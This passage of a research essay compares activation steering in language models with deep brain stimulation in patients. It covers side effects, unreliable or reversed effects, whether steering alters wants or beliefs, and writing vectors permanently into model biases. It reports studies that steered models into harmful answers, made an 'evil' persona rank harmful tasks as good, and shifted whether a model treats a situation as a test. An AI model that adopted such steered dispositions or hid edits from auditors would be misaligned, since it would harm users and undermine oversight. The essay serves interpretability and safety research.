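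Similarly, stimulated patients lose fluency while their scores on a general dementia scale hold steady. In one trial they did score worse on such a scale, but according to *Is Deep Brain Stimulation Associated With Detrimental Effects on Cognitive Functions*, this was because the scale includes fluency questions, and the difference shrank when the researchers left them out. In both fields, producing a long run of words is more easily disrupted than giving a short answer. A steered model that picks the right letter on a multiple-choice question but can't write a sensible paragraph has lost part of its ability, even if it still has the facts.

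### The price of a stronger effect

The loss of ability also depends on how a researcher makes the vector. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 ways of changing a model's behaviour, including written prompts and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They tried to make the model express one of 500 concepts while it answered ordinary instructions. They measured side effects on knowledge, mathematics, bias, refusal and several other abilities and tendencies, and averaged eleven of these measures into one score.

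Side effects generally grew as steering became more effective. In both models, no steering method had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects. The table shows some of the results for the smaller model. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept, its relevance to the instruction and its fluency. "Other languages" is the average for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

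| Method | Gain in concept (English) | Loss of relevance (English) | Loss of relevance (other languages) | Loss of fluency (English) | Loss of fluency (other languages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Difference between two averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Trained vectors at every layer | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The second row shows the simple method used in many steering experiments, including those on corrigibility and persona vectors. It gained little and lost nearly as much in relevance and fluency. In the other languages, the gain stayed at 0.31 while the losses more than doubled. The method in the third row, which Heyman and Vandeputte designed to imitate the effect of a prompt, adjusts its strength from token to token. It had a stronger effect than the prompt and kept the text fluent, but the answers were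 less relevant to the question.

Weak steering sometimes improved an ability the researchers had not targeted. Reversing the vector removed the improvement or turned it into a loss, so the improvement did not come just from adding a little noise. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model's representations of some concepts overlap, so steering one also changes others.

Many of these concepts are topics rather than dispositions such as generosity, and both models are small by current standards. The scores for concept, relevance and fluency also come from a model, which may judge text differently from people. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), human ratings of how easy the text was to understand varied considerably, especially under strong steering, and partly depended on the prompt. A model's ratings of the same kind of text varied much less.

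### Inputs on which a vector backfires

Steering can improve answers on average while making many of them worse. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan et al., 2024) showed that a vector's effect varied greatly from one input to the next. Some behaviours hardly responded at any layer or strength, and for some concepts the vector had the opposite of its intended effect.

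Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis posted in 2026, looks for the cause in how researchers build the vectors. The usual method averages the differences between activations with and without a behaviour. Suppose the difference is (1, 0) in three of four training pairs and (−0.6, 0.8) in the fourth. Each difference has length one, and their average is (0.6, 0.2). On an input like the first three, adding this average moves the model 0.6 in the right direction. On an input like the fourth, it moves the model 0.6 × (−0.6) + 0.2 × 0.8 = −0.2, which is away from the behaviour. Raising the strength to 5 changes these movements to 3 and −1, so the vector works better on most inputs but pushes the model further from the behaviour on the rest.

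Braun tested steering vectors for 36 behaviours in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences within the training pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the activations with and without the behaviour formed two well-separated groups along the vector. A developer can check both conditions before steering the model.

Rewording the training prompts did not solve the problem. Seven styles of prompt produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well and tended to struggle with the same behaviours. This suggests that the difficulty lies in how the model represents those behaviours, which a single direction may not capture. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) gives one possible account of what a single direction misses, in which activations are arranged around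 a central axis and only some sectors around it are sensitive to the vector. Adding the same vector can therefore succeed on one input and fail on another.

### One vector that steers towards four tasks

The research note *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives one example where stronger steering does not produce more of the same concept, and another where adding two vectors does not combine their effects. Neither result would be expected if a model represents a concept as a direction.

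In the first experiment, Hewitt trained a single vector to steer a model towards four tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment. At each of four strengths, the vector produces a different one of these tasks and none of the others. In the second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer well towards their own task. Added together, they steer towards a third, unrelated task.

A small example shows how a network can do this. Networks contain units that output nothing until their input passes a threshold. Three such units can compute

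max(0, α − 1) − 2 max(0, α − 2) + max(0, α − 3)

where α is the strength. The result is zero up to a strength of 1, rises to 1 at a strength of 2, and is back to zero at 3. If this number controls a task, the model does the task only at strengths between 1 and 3. Other units with other thresholds could control other tasks.

Adding two vectors together can also have unexpected effects. Suppose a researcher adds amounts x and y of two vectors, and three tasks depend on max(0, x − y), max(0, y − x) and max(0, x + y − 1), respectively. Adding one unit of the first vector alone turns on only the first task, and adding one unit of the second alone turns on only the second task. Adding one unit of each turns on only the third.

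A stronger current in deep brain stimulation has new effects largely because it reaches more tissue. A stronger steering vector is added at the same place in the model and in the same direction, but it can still have new effects because later layers respond differently to a larger change in activations. A developer who has tested a vector at one strength therefore can't be sure what it will do at another, and two vectors that are each safe alone may not be safe together.

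Hewitt found these vectors by optimisation, so they could be called unnatural. They may not correspond to anything the model uses, unlike a difference between averages or a direction from a sparse autoencoder. Hewitt sees no reason to call those directions more natural, arguing that an average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is also an odd object, and that trained vectors steer better and damage the text less. Hewitt asks anyone who relies on the distinction to define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes these counterexamples, and accepts that someone may succeed.

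Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* gives some support to this reply. Shukla checked whether vectors for 950 concepts, taken from four steering methods, contained the autoencoder features for the same concepts. The right feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4 percent of the time, no better than chance. Vectors from common methods may therefore be no closer to a model's own concepts than Hewitt's are, although the autoencoder features could also be a poor standard.

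Hewitt's results show that this can happen, but not how often it happens with vectors that nobody trained to behave this way. In the investment experiment, for example, the model chose bonds more and more often as the strength of the caution feature rose. Hewitt accepts that some directions may well work this simply, but argues that people responsible for a model's safety should not rely on it.

### Larger models and a question about a bird

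Steering is useful only within a range of strengths high enough to change the model's behaviour and low enough to keep it coherent. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, the forum post that compared strong steering to a delusion, predicts that this range will shrink as models improve, and reports a small informal test on Gemma 3 models of different sizes.

The post describes a steering vector that Claude built from the difference between "owl" and "hawk" at the end of a sentence about the caracara, a kind of falcon. Each model was asked what type of bird a caracara is, at increasing strengths, and the post counts how many answers contained the word "owl". To measure loss of ability, the models also attempted five simple coding problems under the same steering. The smaller models gave the false answer while they could still write code, but the larger ones became incoherent before they gave it,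 so no strength worked. Two more questions, one about geography and one about planets, gave a similar pattern in the three smallest models, and the range of usable strengths narrowed as model size increased.

Commenters objected that the method was too crude to support a forecast. One suggested that simply adding a steering vector may push a larger model's activations outside their normal range, and that a better method could avoid this. Another recommended steering more layers and asking more varied questions, and reported no clear limit with a different technique on Gemma 3 models of up to 12 billion parameters. The post's three factual questions and five coding problems are also too few to establish a trend. The author agreed that the idea needs more rigorous testing, and said the post was only meant to point out a possible problem.

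The author's explanation is that larger models store a fact more redundantly, across more layers, so a single vector has trouble overriding it. If so, false answers would be particularly hard to produce by steering, and we could infer little about dispositions from the result. Cao and colleagues steered a 27-billion-parameter model into giving many more harmful answers that were still coherent, so a vector could change at least one disposition in a model of that size before the model broke down.

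## Whether the intervention changes wants or beliefs

Choices depend on both wants and beliefs, so a changed choice does not by itself show that wants have changed. A steered model that gives harmful answers may have stopped caring about harm, or it may have come to treat the request as fiction. Similarly, the Dutch man whose stimulation made him manic ran up serious debts while he had delusions of grandeur. He may have cared about debt as much as before but expected to be rich soon.

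### One bet accepted for two reasons

Suppose a bet has a 45 percent chance of winning 10 and a 55 percent chance of losing 10. Its expected value is 0.45 × 10 − 0.55 × 10 = −1, so a person who goes by expected value refuses it. If stimulation makes this person believe that the chance of winning is 60 percent, the bet seems worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = +2, and they accept it. If they still know the true odds but stimulation makes them feel losses only half as much, the bet is worth 0.45 × 10 − 0.55 × 5 = +1.75 to them, and they also accept it.

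The person's priorities have changed only in the second case, but the person accepts the bet in both, so an experimenter who offers only this bet can't tell the cases apart. Also offering the other side of the bet, with a 55 percent chance of winning 10 and a 45 percent chance of losing 10, helps to distinguish them.

| | Original bet | Other side | Stated chance of winning the original bet |
|---|---|---|---|
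| No change | −1 (refuse) | +1 (accept) | 45% |
| Believes the chance is 60% | +2 (accept) | −2 (refuse) | 60% |
| Feels losses half as much | +1.75 (accept) | +3.25 (accept) | 45% |

A false belief about the odds of a bet makes one side look better and the other look worse, while minding losses less makes both sides more attractive.

Patients played two card games under stimulation, and neither game let them bet on the other side. So when they bet less, they may have minded losing more or expected to lose more often. The odds were easy to work out from the cards, which makes a change of belief less likely but doesn't rule it out.

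### Steering as a change in prior belief

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) argues that steering changes a model's beliefs. Its account starts from Bayes' rule, a formula for how far evidence should move a belief. The updated odds of a hypothesis are its prior odds, meaning the odds it was given before the evidence, multiplied by how much better it explains the evidence than its alternative does.

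The hypotheses here are concepts that the model learned in training, such as a kind of character it might be playing. Examples in the prompt act as evidence for one concept over its alternative, while steering changes the prior. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log odds = am + b + γN^(1−α)

In this equation, m is the steering strength and N is the number of examples in the prompt. The constant b is the log odds with no steering and no examples, a is how much each unit of strength adds to the log odds, and γ is the weight of the evidence. The constant α makes each new example count for less than the one before. The probability of the concept is 1/(1 + exp(−log odds)).

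The term am is based on the assumption that the model represents a concept as a direction, and that the log odds rise in proportion to the residual stream's component along that direction. If so, adding the vector shifts the log odds by the same amount for every input. Hewitt's counterexamples show that this assumption can fail, so the equation needs testing.

Suppose a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so the evidence grows with the square root of N. With 16 examples and no steering, the log odds are −6 + 4 = −2, and the model answers in character about 12 percent of the time. A steering strength of 1 raises the log odds to 0, or 50 percent, and a strength of 2 raises them to 2, or 88 percent.

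The equation makes three predictions. As the evidence builds up, the probability should stay low, climb quickly and then level off, forming an S-shaped curve. It should follow the same kind of curve as the strength increases. Because the two effects add together, steering should also change how many examples the model needs before the character's answer becomes the likelier one. Setting the log odds to zero gives this number:

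N* = [−(am + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

In the case above, the model needs 36 examples without steering, 16 at a strength of 1, and 64 at a strength of −1. Its behaviour changes fastest near these thresholds. At a strength of 1, going from 9 examples to 25 raises the probability of the behaviour from 27 to 73 percent.

### How well the equation fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested these predictions mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, using five characters: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. They showed the model up to 128 questions about whether it would say a particular statement, each answered as the character would, and then asked it a new question of the same kind. They repeated this at many steering strengths and averaged the results over 100 random sets of examples.

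For each character, they fitted the four constants to 725 of these averages. To check the fit, they left out a few neighbouring strengths at a time and predicted the missing results from the rest. The predicted probabilities correlated with the model's actual ones at r = 0.98, and the predicted number of examples at which the character took over correlated with the actual number at r = 0.97.

The equation fitted the probabilities about as well in Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. It also worked for a task unrelated to character, in which the model learned to mislabel the mood of financial sentences (r = 0.96). The fit was somewhat looser for traits that were already likely to appear in the model's descriptions of itself (r = 0.87).

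The equation fails when steering is too strong. The model's answers then drift towards an even split between yes and no, even after many examples. The predicted curve was accurate up to a strength of about 1.5 for the two nihilistic characters and about 3 for the others. In another model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The equation also describes averages better than single answers, so a developer can't use it to predict whether a vector will backfire on a particular input.

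### Belief or preference

A close fit to Bigelow and colleagues' S-shaped formula does not show that steering changes beliefs. They measured "belief" by how often the model answered yes or no in character, and those answers could equally express a preference. *Why Steering Works* (2026) uses a similar formula but describes steering as shifting a preference. Its formula also includes a term that weakens the effect at high steering strength.

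In a standard economic model, the log odds of choosing an option are likewise proportional to how much more the chooser values it than the alternative. Treating the term *am* as added value instead of added belief predicts exactly the same curves, so both explanations fit the answers, as they did with the bet.

The results support the more limited conclusion that examples and steering probably act on some common quantity, whatever one calls it, because their effects add up so neatly. One can also make up for the other, since the model still took on a character it had been steered away from after it saw enough examples.

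### If steering changes the model's role

Suppose steering mainly changes what a model believes about its role or situation. A nurse who thinks an emergency is a drill may walk instead of run, even though she cares about her patients as much as ever. A steered model might give dangerous advice because it believes it is writing a villain's lines. It would still have its concern for people, and correcting the mistake should lead it to act on that concern again. Researchers have also used steering to change whether a model treats a situation as a test.

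One could check this by telling the steered model that the request is real and that someone will act on the answer. If the model was only mistaken about its situation, it should change its answer. If it doesn't, a change in what it wants becomes more likely, although a strong enough vector might also keep it from believing the correction.

However, giving a language model a new role can also give it new wants. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* describes a "preference vector", a direction that controlled task choices in Gemma-3-27B and was derived from the model's choices as an ordinary assistant. Harmless tasks scored 4.52 points higher than harmful ones along this vector, but when the model was told to play an evil character, harmful tasks scored 1.15 points higher. A second measure, which used the same choices but a separate model's representation of the text, did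 not reverse. This suggests that the evil character represents harmful tasks as good, and does not just recognise that they are harmful.

A change in the model's belief about its role could therefore change what it pursues in many situations. If caring is defined functionally, the model would then care about different things for as long as the role lasted. The nurse's priorities, by contrast, are the same in a drill and an emergency.

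Steering can also change a model's choices without an obvious change of role. In the same experiments, the researchers added the preference vector to the words describing one task and subtracted it from the words describing another. The model then had a 99 percent chance of choosing the first task, compared with about 1 percent when the vectors were reversed. A random direction had no effect. Similar steering worked under six personas, and it could make the model choose a task that its persona would normally reject. A change of role would presumably favour the same kind of task each time, but the model favoured whichever task the researchers had added the vector to. The method did not work on Qwen-3.5-122B, so this evidence comes from one model.

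### Effort and reward in patients

Amstutz and colleagues, whose ten patients accepted the same share of offers before and after surgery, varied reward and effort separately to see how each affected the patients' choices. Each offer, shown as a picture of an apple tree, paired a reward of 1 to 15 apples, worth about a cent each, with a squeeze of 10 to 80 percent of the patient's strongest grip. There were six levels of reward and six of effort, and patients saw all 36 combinations five times. A patient who cared more about the money should respond more strongly to larger rewards, while minding effort less should mainly affect responses to the hardest offers.

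About half of the patients had an impulse control disorder, usually a mild one. These patients accepted more offers than the others at the two highest levels of effort, but they did not respond significantly more to larger rewards. This suggests that they minded effort less, not that they wanted the money more. They also accepted no more offers than healthy people who had done the same task, so Amstutz and colleagues interpret the difference as greater motivation rather than impulsive choice.

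This difference was associated with the disorder, and the study does not show that stimulation caused it. The only effect of stimulation was to make decisions about a third of a second faster. Among the 33 patients who had had stimulators longer, those with a disorder also took more dopamine medication, an average of 692 milligrams a day compared with 400 for those without. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but they could not assign the disorder at random.

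Separating effort from reward still does not separate wants from beliefs. Patients earned nothing if they failed to hold the squeeze for two seconds, so those who were confident in their grip had more reason to accept a hard offer. The researchers had also told patients that a quarter of accepted offers would need no squeeze at all. Suppose a patient values a reward at 8 and, on the same scale, minds the squeeze at 12. The average effort is then 0.75 × 12 = 9, so they should refuse. If they believed that half of accepted offers needed no squeeze, the average would seem to be only 6, and they would accept while minding effort as much as before. The researchers did not test what patients believed about their grip or about how often they would have to squeeze.

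Other experiments have produced conflicting results on how stimulation affects such choices. *Deep Brain Stimulation Increases Motivation to Obtain Larger Rewards in Parkinson's Disease* (Brener, Pegolo and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 people with the stimulator on and off. With it on, acceptance rose more steeply as the reward grew, whether the points went to the patient or to someone else. *Double dissociation of dopamine and subthalamic nucleus stimulation* (Pagnier, Asaad and Frank, 2024) found in nine patients that stimulation made choices less sensitive to both reward and effort, which the paper attributes to a lower decision threshold. Patients in that study gave more weight to rewards and less to effort when they took their dopamine medication. But in *Subthalamic nucleus stimulation normalises effort-based decision-making in Parkinson's disease* (Atkinson-Clement, Cavazzini and colleagues,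 2018), levodopa, the main such drug, had no effect by itself, while stimulation brought patients' choices to the level of healthy people.

All of these groups were small, and five of Brener and colleagues' participants had electrodes in the globus pallidus instead of the subthalamic nucleus. The experiments do not yet show reliably which part of the decision the stimulation changes.

### What patients believe about their chances

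Some experiments suggest that stimulation changes what patients believe. In *Subthalamic stimulation modulates self-estimation of patients with Parkinson's disease*, Florin, Mueller and colleagues (2013) gave patients a calculation task and let them choose how to be paid for it. Given how well they did, more of the patients with stimulators chose to compete for pay in a tournament. Some patients with scores in the lowest quarter also chose the tournament.

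Florin and colleagues conclude that stimulation made patients both more willing to take risks and more likely to overestimate their own performance. Either change could explain why a weak performer would enter a tournament. If overestimation is the main reason, accurate feedback about their scores should lead these patients to stay out.

Paliwal, Mosley and colleagues (2019), in *Subjective estimates of uncertainty during gambling and impulsivity*, studied patients' beliefs about how quickly the odds change. Impulsive behaviour can make sense to someone who thinks the future is unpredictable. In their example, a person with money to invest might spend it now if they feared a military coup or a market crash. The researchers had 38 patients play virtual slot machines before surgery and again three months after it, and fitted a model of how each patient updated their beliefs. After surgery,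 the patients bet as though they thought the odds changed more readily. Higher estimates of uncertainty were associated with greater impulsiveness, although the group as a whole had become slightly less impulsive.

To infer these beliefs from the bets, Paliwal and colleagues had to assume how a belief turns into a bet. A patient whose priorities had changed might not fit that assumption. Here too, changes in medication after surgery are another possible explanation.

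Asking patients directly avoids the first problem. *No effect of subthalamic deep brain stimulation on metacognition in Parkinson's disease* (Trenado, Boschheidgen and colleagues, 2023) tested 12 patients, who chose repeatedly between two symbols, one of which usually led to a happy face. The better symbol changed from time to time, and in some rounds patients rated their confidence from 1 to 6. They chose correctly 76 percent of the time with stimulation and 77 percent without.

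Confidence was significantly related to accuracy only with the stimulator off, which might mean that stimulation made patients worse judges of their own choices. But a more refined measure of how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones was slightly, though not significantly, better with the stimulator on. The experiment recorded choices and judgements in the same task under the same stimulation, as a test of wants and beliefs requires. However, it measured learning rather than willingness to take risks, and patients reported how sure they were rather than what they thought the odds were.

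### Testing choices and judgements together

A better experiment would test choices and factual judgements about the same options under the same intervention. Patients would play a betting game with the stimulator on and off, without knowing which, and would see both sides of many bets. In separate rounds they would estimate the chance of winning and be paid for accuracy. The researchers would keep the medication constant and allow time for each decision, so that rushing could not explain the result.

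With a model, the researchers would add the same vector at the same layer, position and strength in every conversation, and use random directions as a control. They would ask the model to make a choice in some conversations, and in others ask it about the odds, what would happen to the people affected, what those people would want, and whether the situation was real. Keeping the conversations separate would prevent the model from adjusting one answer to match another.

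The test should also include clearly bad bets, such as a 20 percent chance of winning 10 against an 80 percent chance of losing 10. Someone who feels losses half as much would still refuse this bet, because it is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2 to them. A model that accepted it while giving the correct odds might just be more likely to say "accept".

A model's stated judgements are not enough evidence on their own, because Kocielnik and colleagues could push a model's self-description and its play in opposite directions. A model might state the true odds but act on different ones. Offering it both sides of each bet would help reveal this. The best evidence that an intervention changed what a model cares about and left its knowledge intact would be choices that shift consistently across many subjects, including on both sides of the same bets, while the model's judgements stay accurate.

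No study appears to have done this in full, in patients or in models. The closest in models is probably Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They found one direction that can make a model judge harmless instructions to be harmful, and another that tends to make it refuse without reversing its judgement of harm. Steering can therefore change what a model does while leaving a relevant judgement mostly in place. But refusal is a single trained response, and refusing more often does not show that a model cares more about preventing harm.

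That experiment's measure of judgement also depends on how the researchers ask the question. They had the model answer a follow-up question with "No" or "Certainly". When a commenter in an online discussion of the work asked what would happen without those fixed answers, the reply was that the steered model might ignore the question and decline.

The investment experiment by Chen, Didisheim and colleagues also doesn't show whether the intervention changed the model's wants or its beliefs, because its factual questions were not about the fund the model was offered. The model could have answered them correctly and still overestimated how likely the S&P 500 fund was to lose money, and that false belief alone would have led it to choose the bonds.

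Some evidence also suggests that one vector could change both wants and beliefs. The preference vector in Gemma-3-27B came only from choices between tasks, but true statements scored about 1.9 standard deviations higher along it than false ones. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* also cites research by Lu and colleagues, who found a single direction in Qwen2.5-14B that controls both value judgements and answers about whether statements are true. In the informal test on Gemma 3, steering made smaller models give a false answer about a bird.

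Researchers could test whether steering changes wants or beliefs by finding a direction that separates true statements from false ones and removing it from the preference vector. If the remaining vector still changed the model's choices but no longer affected its factual judgements, wants and beliefs would be at least partly separable. If it no longer changed the model's choices, the original vector may have worked by changing the model's beliefs.

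## Differences between the two interventions and how changeable an AI's caring is

It matters how long a change lasts and who can undo it, whether the intervention changed wants or beliefs. After years of deep brain stimulation, some effects persist when the current stops, but Mr. B.'s love of Johnny Cash disappeared when his stimulators ran down.

### What remains when the current stops

Pugh (2019), in *No going back?*, distinguishes two senses of "reversible". A change is reversible in the weaker sense if it is not permanent, and in the stronger, "full-blooded" sense if someone can also control when it ends. A common cold is reversible only in the weaker sense, because nobody can decide when it goes away. The effects of deep brain stimulation that depend on the current are reversible in both senses. Inserting the electrode can leave a little scar tissue. Some symptoms caused by the insertion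 fade soon after surgery, but the patient can't choose when.

The brain may also adapt to the current. *Longterm Improvement After Cessation of Chronic Deep Brain Stimulation in Acquired Dystonia* describes earlier research on people with an inherited form of dystonia who had received stimulation for at least five years. When researchers switched the stimulators off, the symptoms returned, but after 48 hours they were still milder than before surgery. Two days may be too short to see the full relapse. *Long-Term Clinical Outcome of Internal Globus Pallidus Deep Brain Stimulation for Dystonia* followed five patients who had stopped stimulation a median of 76 months after surgery and were still better a median of 18 months later. Four had stopped because their doctors saw they had been well for a long time, so they are not typical.

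Pugh cites a hypothesis by Ruge and colleagues that more than four and a half years of stimulation can reorganise the brain. An earlier study found no lasting benefit after six months. If the hypothesis is right, patients have years to decide whether they like the effects before any become permanent.

Stopping stimulation can also have its own effects. *Deep brain stimulation of the internal capsule enhances human cognitive control* reports that animals taken off long-term stimulation for an hour show changes in brain activity that look like a rebound, and that patients relapse slowly over about a week. A patient who has been off stimulation for an hour is therefore not in the same state as before surgery. This is a problem for many of the experiments on risk and patience, which compared patients with the stimulator on and briefly off.

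All of this evidence concerns symptoms and brain activity, so it is unclear whether a new taste or new recklessness could last after stimulation stops. That may depend on which part of the brain is stimulated. *Exploratory study of the long-term footprint of deep brain stimulation* examined animals a month after stimulation had ended. Animals stimulated in the lateral hypothalamus, which helps control appetite, showed lasting changes. Those stimulated in the nucleus accumbens, where Mr. B. had his electrodes, looked much like animals that had electrodes but never received stimulation.

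### Making a steering vector permanent

Steering does not change the model's weights, so even a model steered for a month has not adapted to the vector. The effects end when the researcher stops adding the vector, except in a conversation already under way. There, the text and the stored results of earlier processing can prolong the effects, as they did in Berg and Kaiser's experiment. Starting a new conversation removes these lingering effects. Steering is therefore reversible in Pugh's stronger sense, at least for whoever controls the vector.

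The same person can also make the change permanent with one small edit. The last step in a layer usually multiplies the layer's internal activity, z, by a matrix of weights, W, and adds a bias, b. The bias is a fixed list of numbers that does not depend on the input. The layer adds the result to the residual stream:

h_new = h + Wz + b

Steering adds αv at the same point, and the terms can be regrouped:

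h + Wz + b + αv = h + Wz + (b + αv)

Replacing the bias b with b + αv therefore produces the same stream as steering at every token position, for every input. The later layers receive the same numbers, so the model behaves identically. For example, if b is (0.1, −0.2) and αv is (1.8, 2.4), the new bias is (1.9, 2.2). Many recent models have no bias at this point, but a developer can add one equal to αv. In Llama-3.1-8B, this means adding 4,096 numbers to a model with about 8 billion, or roughly one for every two million.

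*Why Steering Works* uses this equivalence to compare steering with training. Ordinary fine-tuning can change both W and b. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, adds a small trainable correction to W, while steering changes only b. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) steered LLaMA-7B with vectors for truthfulness, which raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 30.5 to 42.3 percent, compared with 31.2 percent for a random direction. The researchers then released a Llama 2 model with vectors of this kind written into its biases, so anyone who downloads it gets the steered version.

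The equivalence holds only if the vector and its strength are the same everywhere. The researchers who made Golden Gate Claude adjusted the push from token to token, and no fixed bias can do that. Removing a direction also depends on the input, but it can go into the weight matrix. With v scaled to length one,

Wz − v(v·Wz) = (W − vvᵀW)z

so the developer replaces W with W − vvᵀW in every matrix that writes to the stream. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, use edits of this second type. They state that a constant vector cannot be absorbed into the weights, which is true of the matrices but not of the biases.

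Researchers tested whether a permanent edit survives further training. In five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, they amplified a direction for short answers, which cut the average answer from 107.8 tokens to 60.7. After fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, the average was 68.6 tokens. The three Llama models kept giving short answers, but SOLAR's answers returned to their original length. Another edit, which suppressed refusal, lost 69 percent of its effect, probably because about one in a thousand training examples was a refusal.

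Across all these runs, training reversed less than 1 percent of the edit, so the models had recovered their old behaviour in some other way. An auditor who checked only the weights would find the edit in place and could wrongly conclude that the model still behaved as edited.

### A few sites or almost any contrast

A surgeon can put electrodes in only a few places, and the clinician then has four settings to adjust. But a researcher can compute a steering vector for almost any property that two sets of text can illustrate. *DIAL* (2026) adds one small network that turns a written instruction into a change to the residual stream. The researchers trained the network on 98,625 instructions, such as "Be humorous", but it also accepts new ones and barely slows the model down.

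The user also chooses how closely the model should follow the instruction. To train the network, the researchers compared the model's next-word probabilities with and without the instruction in the prompt, and combined them at a level α:

P_α ∝ P_without^(1−α) × P_with^α

Suppose the instruction is to write like Shakespeare and the next word must be "thou" or "you". The probability of "thou" is 10 percent without the instruction (odds of 1 to 9) and 60 percent with it (odds of 3 to 2). At α = 0.5 the combined odds are √(1/9 × 3/2), about 0.41, which gives 29 percent. At α = 2 they are (3/2)² ÷ (1/9), about 20, which gives 95 percent. The network learns to produce these in-between and exaggerated versions by changing activations. The researchers stopped at α = 2 because the text the network was learning to imitate became less coherent beyond that.

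Computing a vector does not guarantee that it will work. For instance, the sycophancy vector in Llama 2 slightly reduced sycophancy. A vector is limited by what the model represents and how later layers use it, just as an electrode is limited by anatomy.

### Prompts as a form of steering

The *DIAL* network imitates a prompt by steering. Heyman and Vandeputte argue that a prompt is already a form of steering that the model carries out itself. To measure this steering, they have a model write an answer under an instruction, such as one to flatter the user. They then run the model on that answer with and without the instruction, and the difference in activations at each token is the steering that the instruction supplied.

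In Llama-3.2-3B, this push was strong at some tokens and almost absent at others. Adding one constant vector would match it only if the push always had the same direction and the same size. Heyman and Vandeputte keep the single direction but let the size vary:

h' = h + αλ(h)v, where λ(h) = max(0, w·h + c)

The method uses the learned numbers w and c to set the steering strength from the current activations. The researchers trained it to reproduce the prompted activations, using only answers in which the prompt had worked. They then compared methods on three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination), with strengths chosen so that the steered text was as coherent as the prompted text. The table gives the average trait score out of 100.

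| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference between averages, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Varying strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Varying strength, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

Steering with the simple difference between average activations is much less effective than a prompt. Varying the steering strength helps a lot when steering a single layer. When the researchers steered every layer, constant vectors worked almost as well, perhaps because later layers redistribute the effect to the right tokens.

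For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, the varying method also came close to the prompt's internal effects. From about the tenth layer on, its activations were closer to the prompted ones than a paraphrase of the prompt's were. It worked less well for instructions about format. With Gemma-2-9B, prompts produced the requested format 85.7 percent of the time, and the best steering method did so 71.9 percent of the time. For some of these instructions, a single direction could not reproduce the prompt's effect.

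A set of steering vectors can reproduce the effect of any prompt, but most steering vectors have effects that no prompt can exactly match. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that steering almost surely puts a model into a state that no prompt could produce. Prompts are made of separate tokens, so the states they can reach are isolated points, while a vector can move the stream by any amount in any direction. The proof doesn't establish how close a prompt could come. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) derives the exact condition under which a prompt and a vector have the same effect in an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The condition depends on the current activations, so a vector that satisfies it at one token may not satisfy it at the next.

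A model told to play a villain unsurprisingly writes villainous lines. If the instruction works by pushing the same activations as a steering vector, then similar lines produced by the vector are weaker evidence of a deep change than they first appear. The two methods still differ in practice, because a model can read an instruction and decline it, but the models tested so far often fail to detect a vector.

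### An intrusive thought, a drug or a change of settings

The forum discussion of *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* includes several other comparisons, and each implies something different about what happens to a model's concerns.

Like a steering vector, an intrusive thought usually has definite content. People who have intrusive thoughts keep their own aims and mostly don't act on the thoughts. If steered models responded the same way, they should usually detect the steering and carry on with their task. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes does, but McKenzie and colleagues found such recoveries rare. The post compares strong steering to obsessive-compulsive disorder, but one commenter saw no good reason for the comparison. Patients with the disorder usually suffer from their compulsions, and a model that keeps mentioning a bridge gives no comparable evidence of distress.

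The comparison with a drug accounts for an effect that grows with the dose and for a temporary change in what someone wants. It fits electrical stimulation better than steering towards a particular topic, because neither drugs nor electrical pulses carry content, although pulses act on a much smaller part of the brain than drugs do. The commenter who proposed the comparison also raised the question of consent, and recalled that Golden Gate Claude sometimes tried to change the subject and sometimes seemed thrilled to think about the bridge. The reply was that if safety depends on steering, developers should steer now and make amends later if models turn out to have been harmed.

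The same reply suggested that drugs are more like a change to a model's decoding settings, which control how it picks words from its final probabilities. The best known is temperature, T. Raising it makes unlikely words more common by changing the odds between any two words from r to r^(1/T). If one word is four times as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is twice as likely at a temperature of 2. The more likely word stays ahead at any temperature, whereas steering can reverse the order, as it did when Gemma-3-27B switched from one task to another. A change in temperature is therefore a poor model of a change in preference, in brains or in language models.

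Another commenter thought hormones closely resemble steering vectors, but pointed out that the brain produces hormones itself and has developed along with them, while a vector comes from outside. This difference is smaller for the emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came from the model's own activations. A stimulator's regular pulses are more foreign to the brain than those vectors are to the model.

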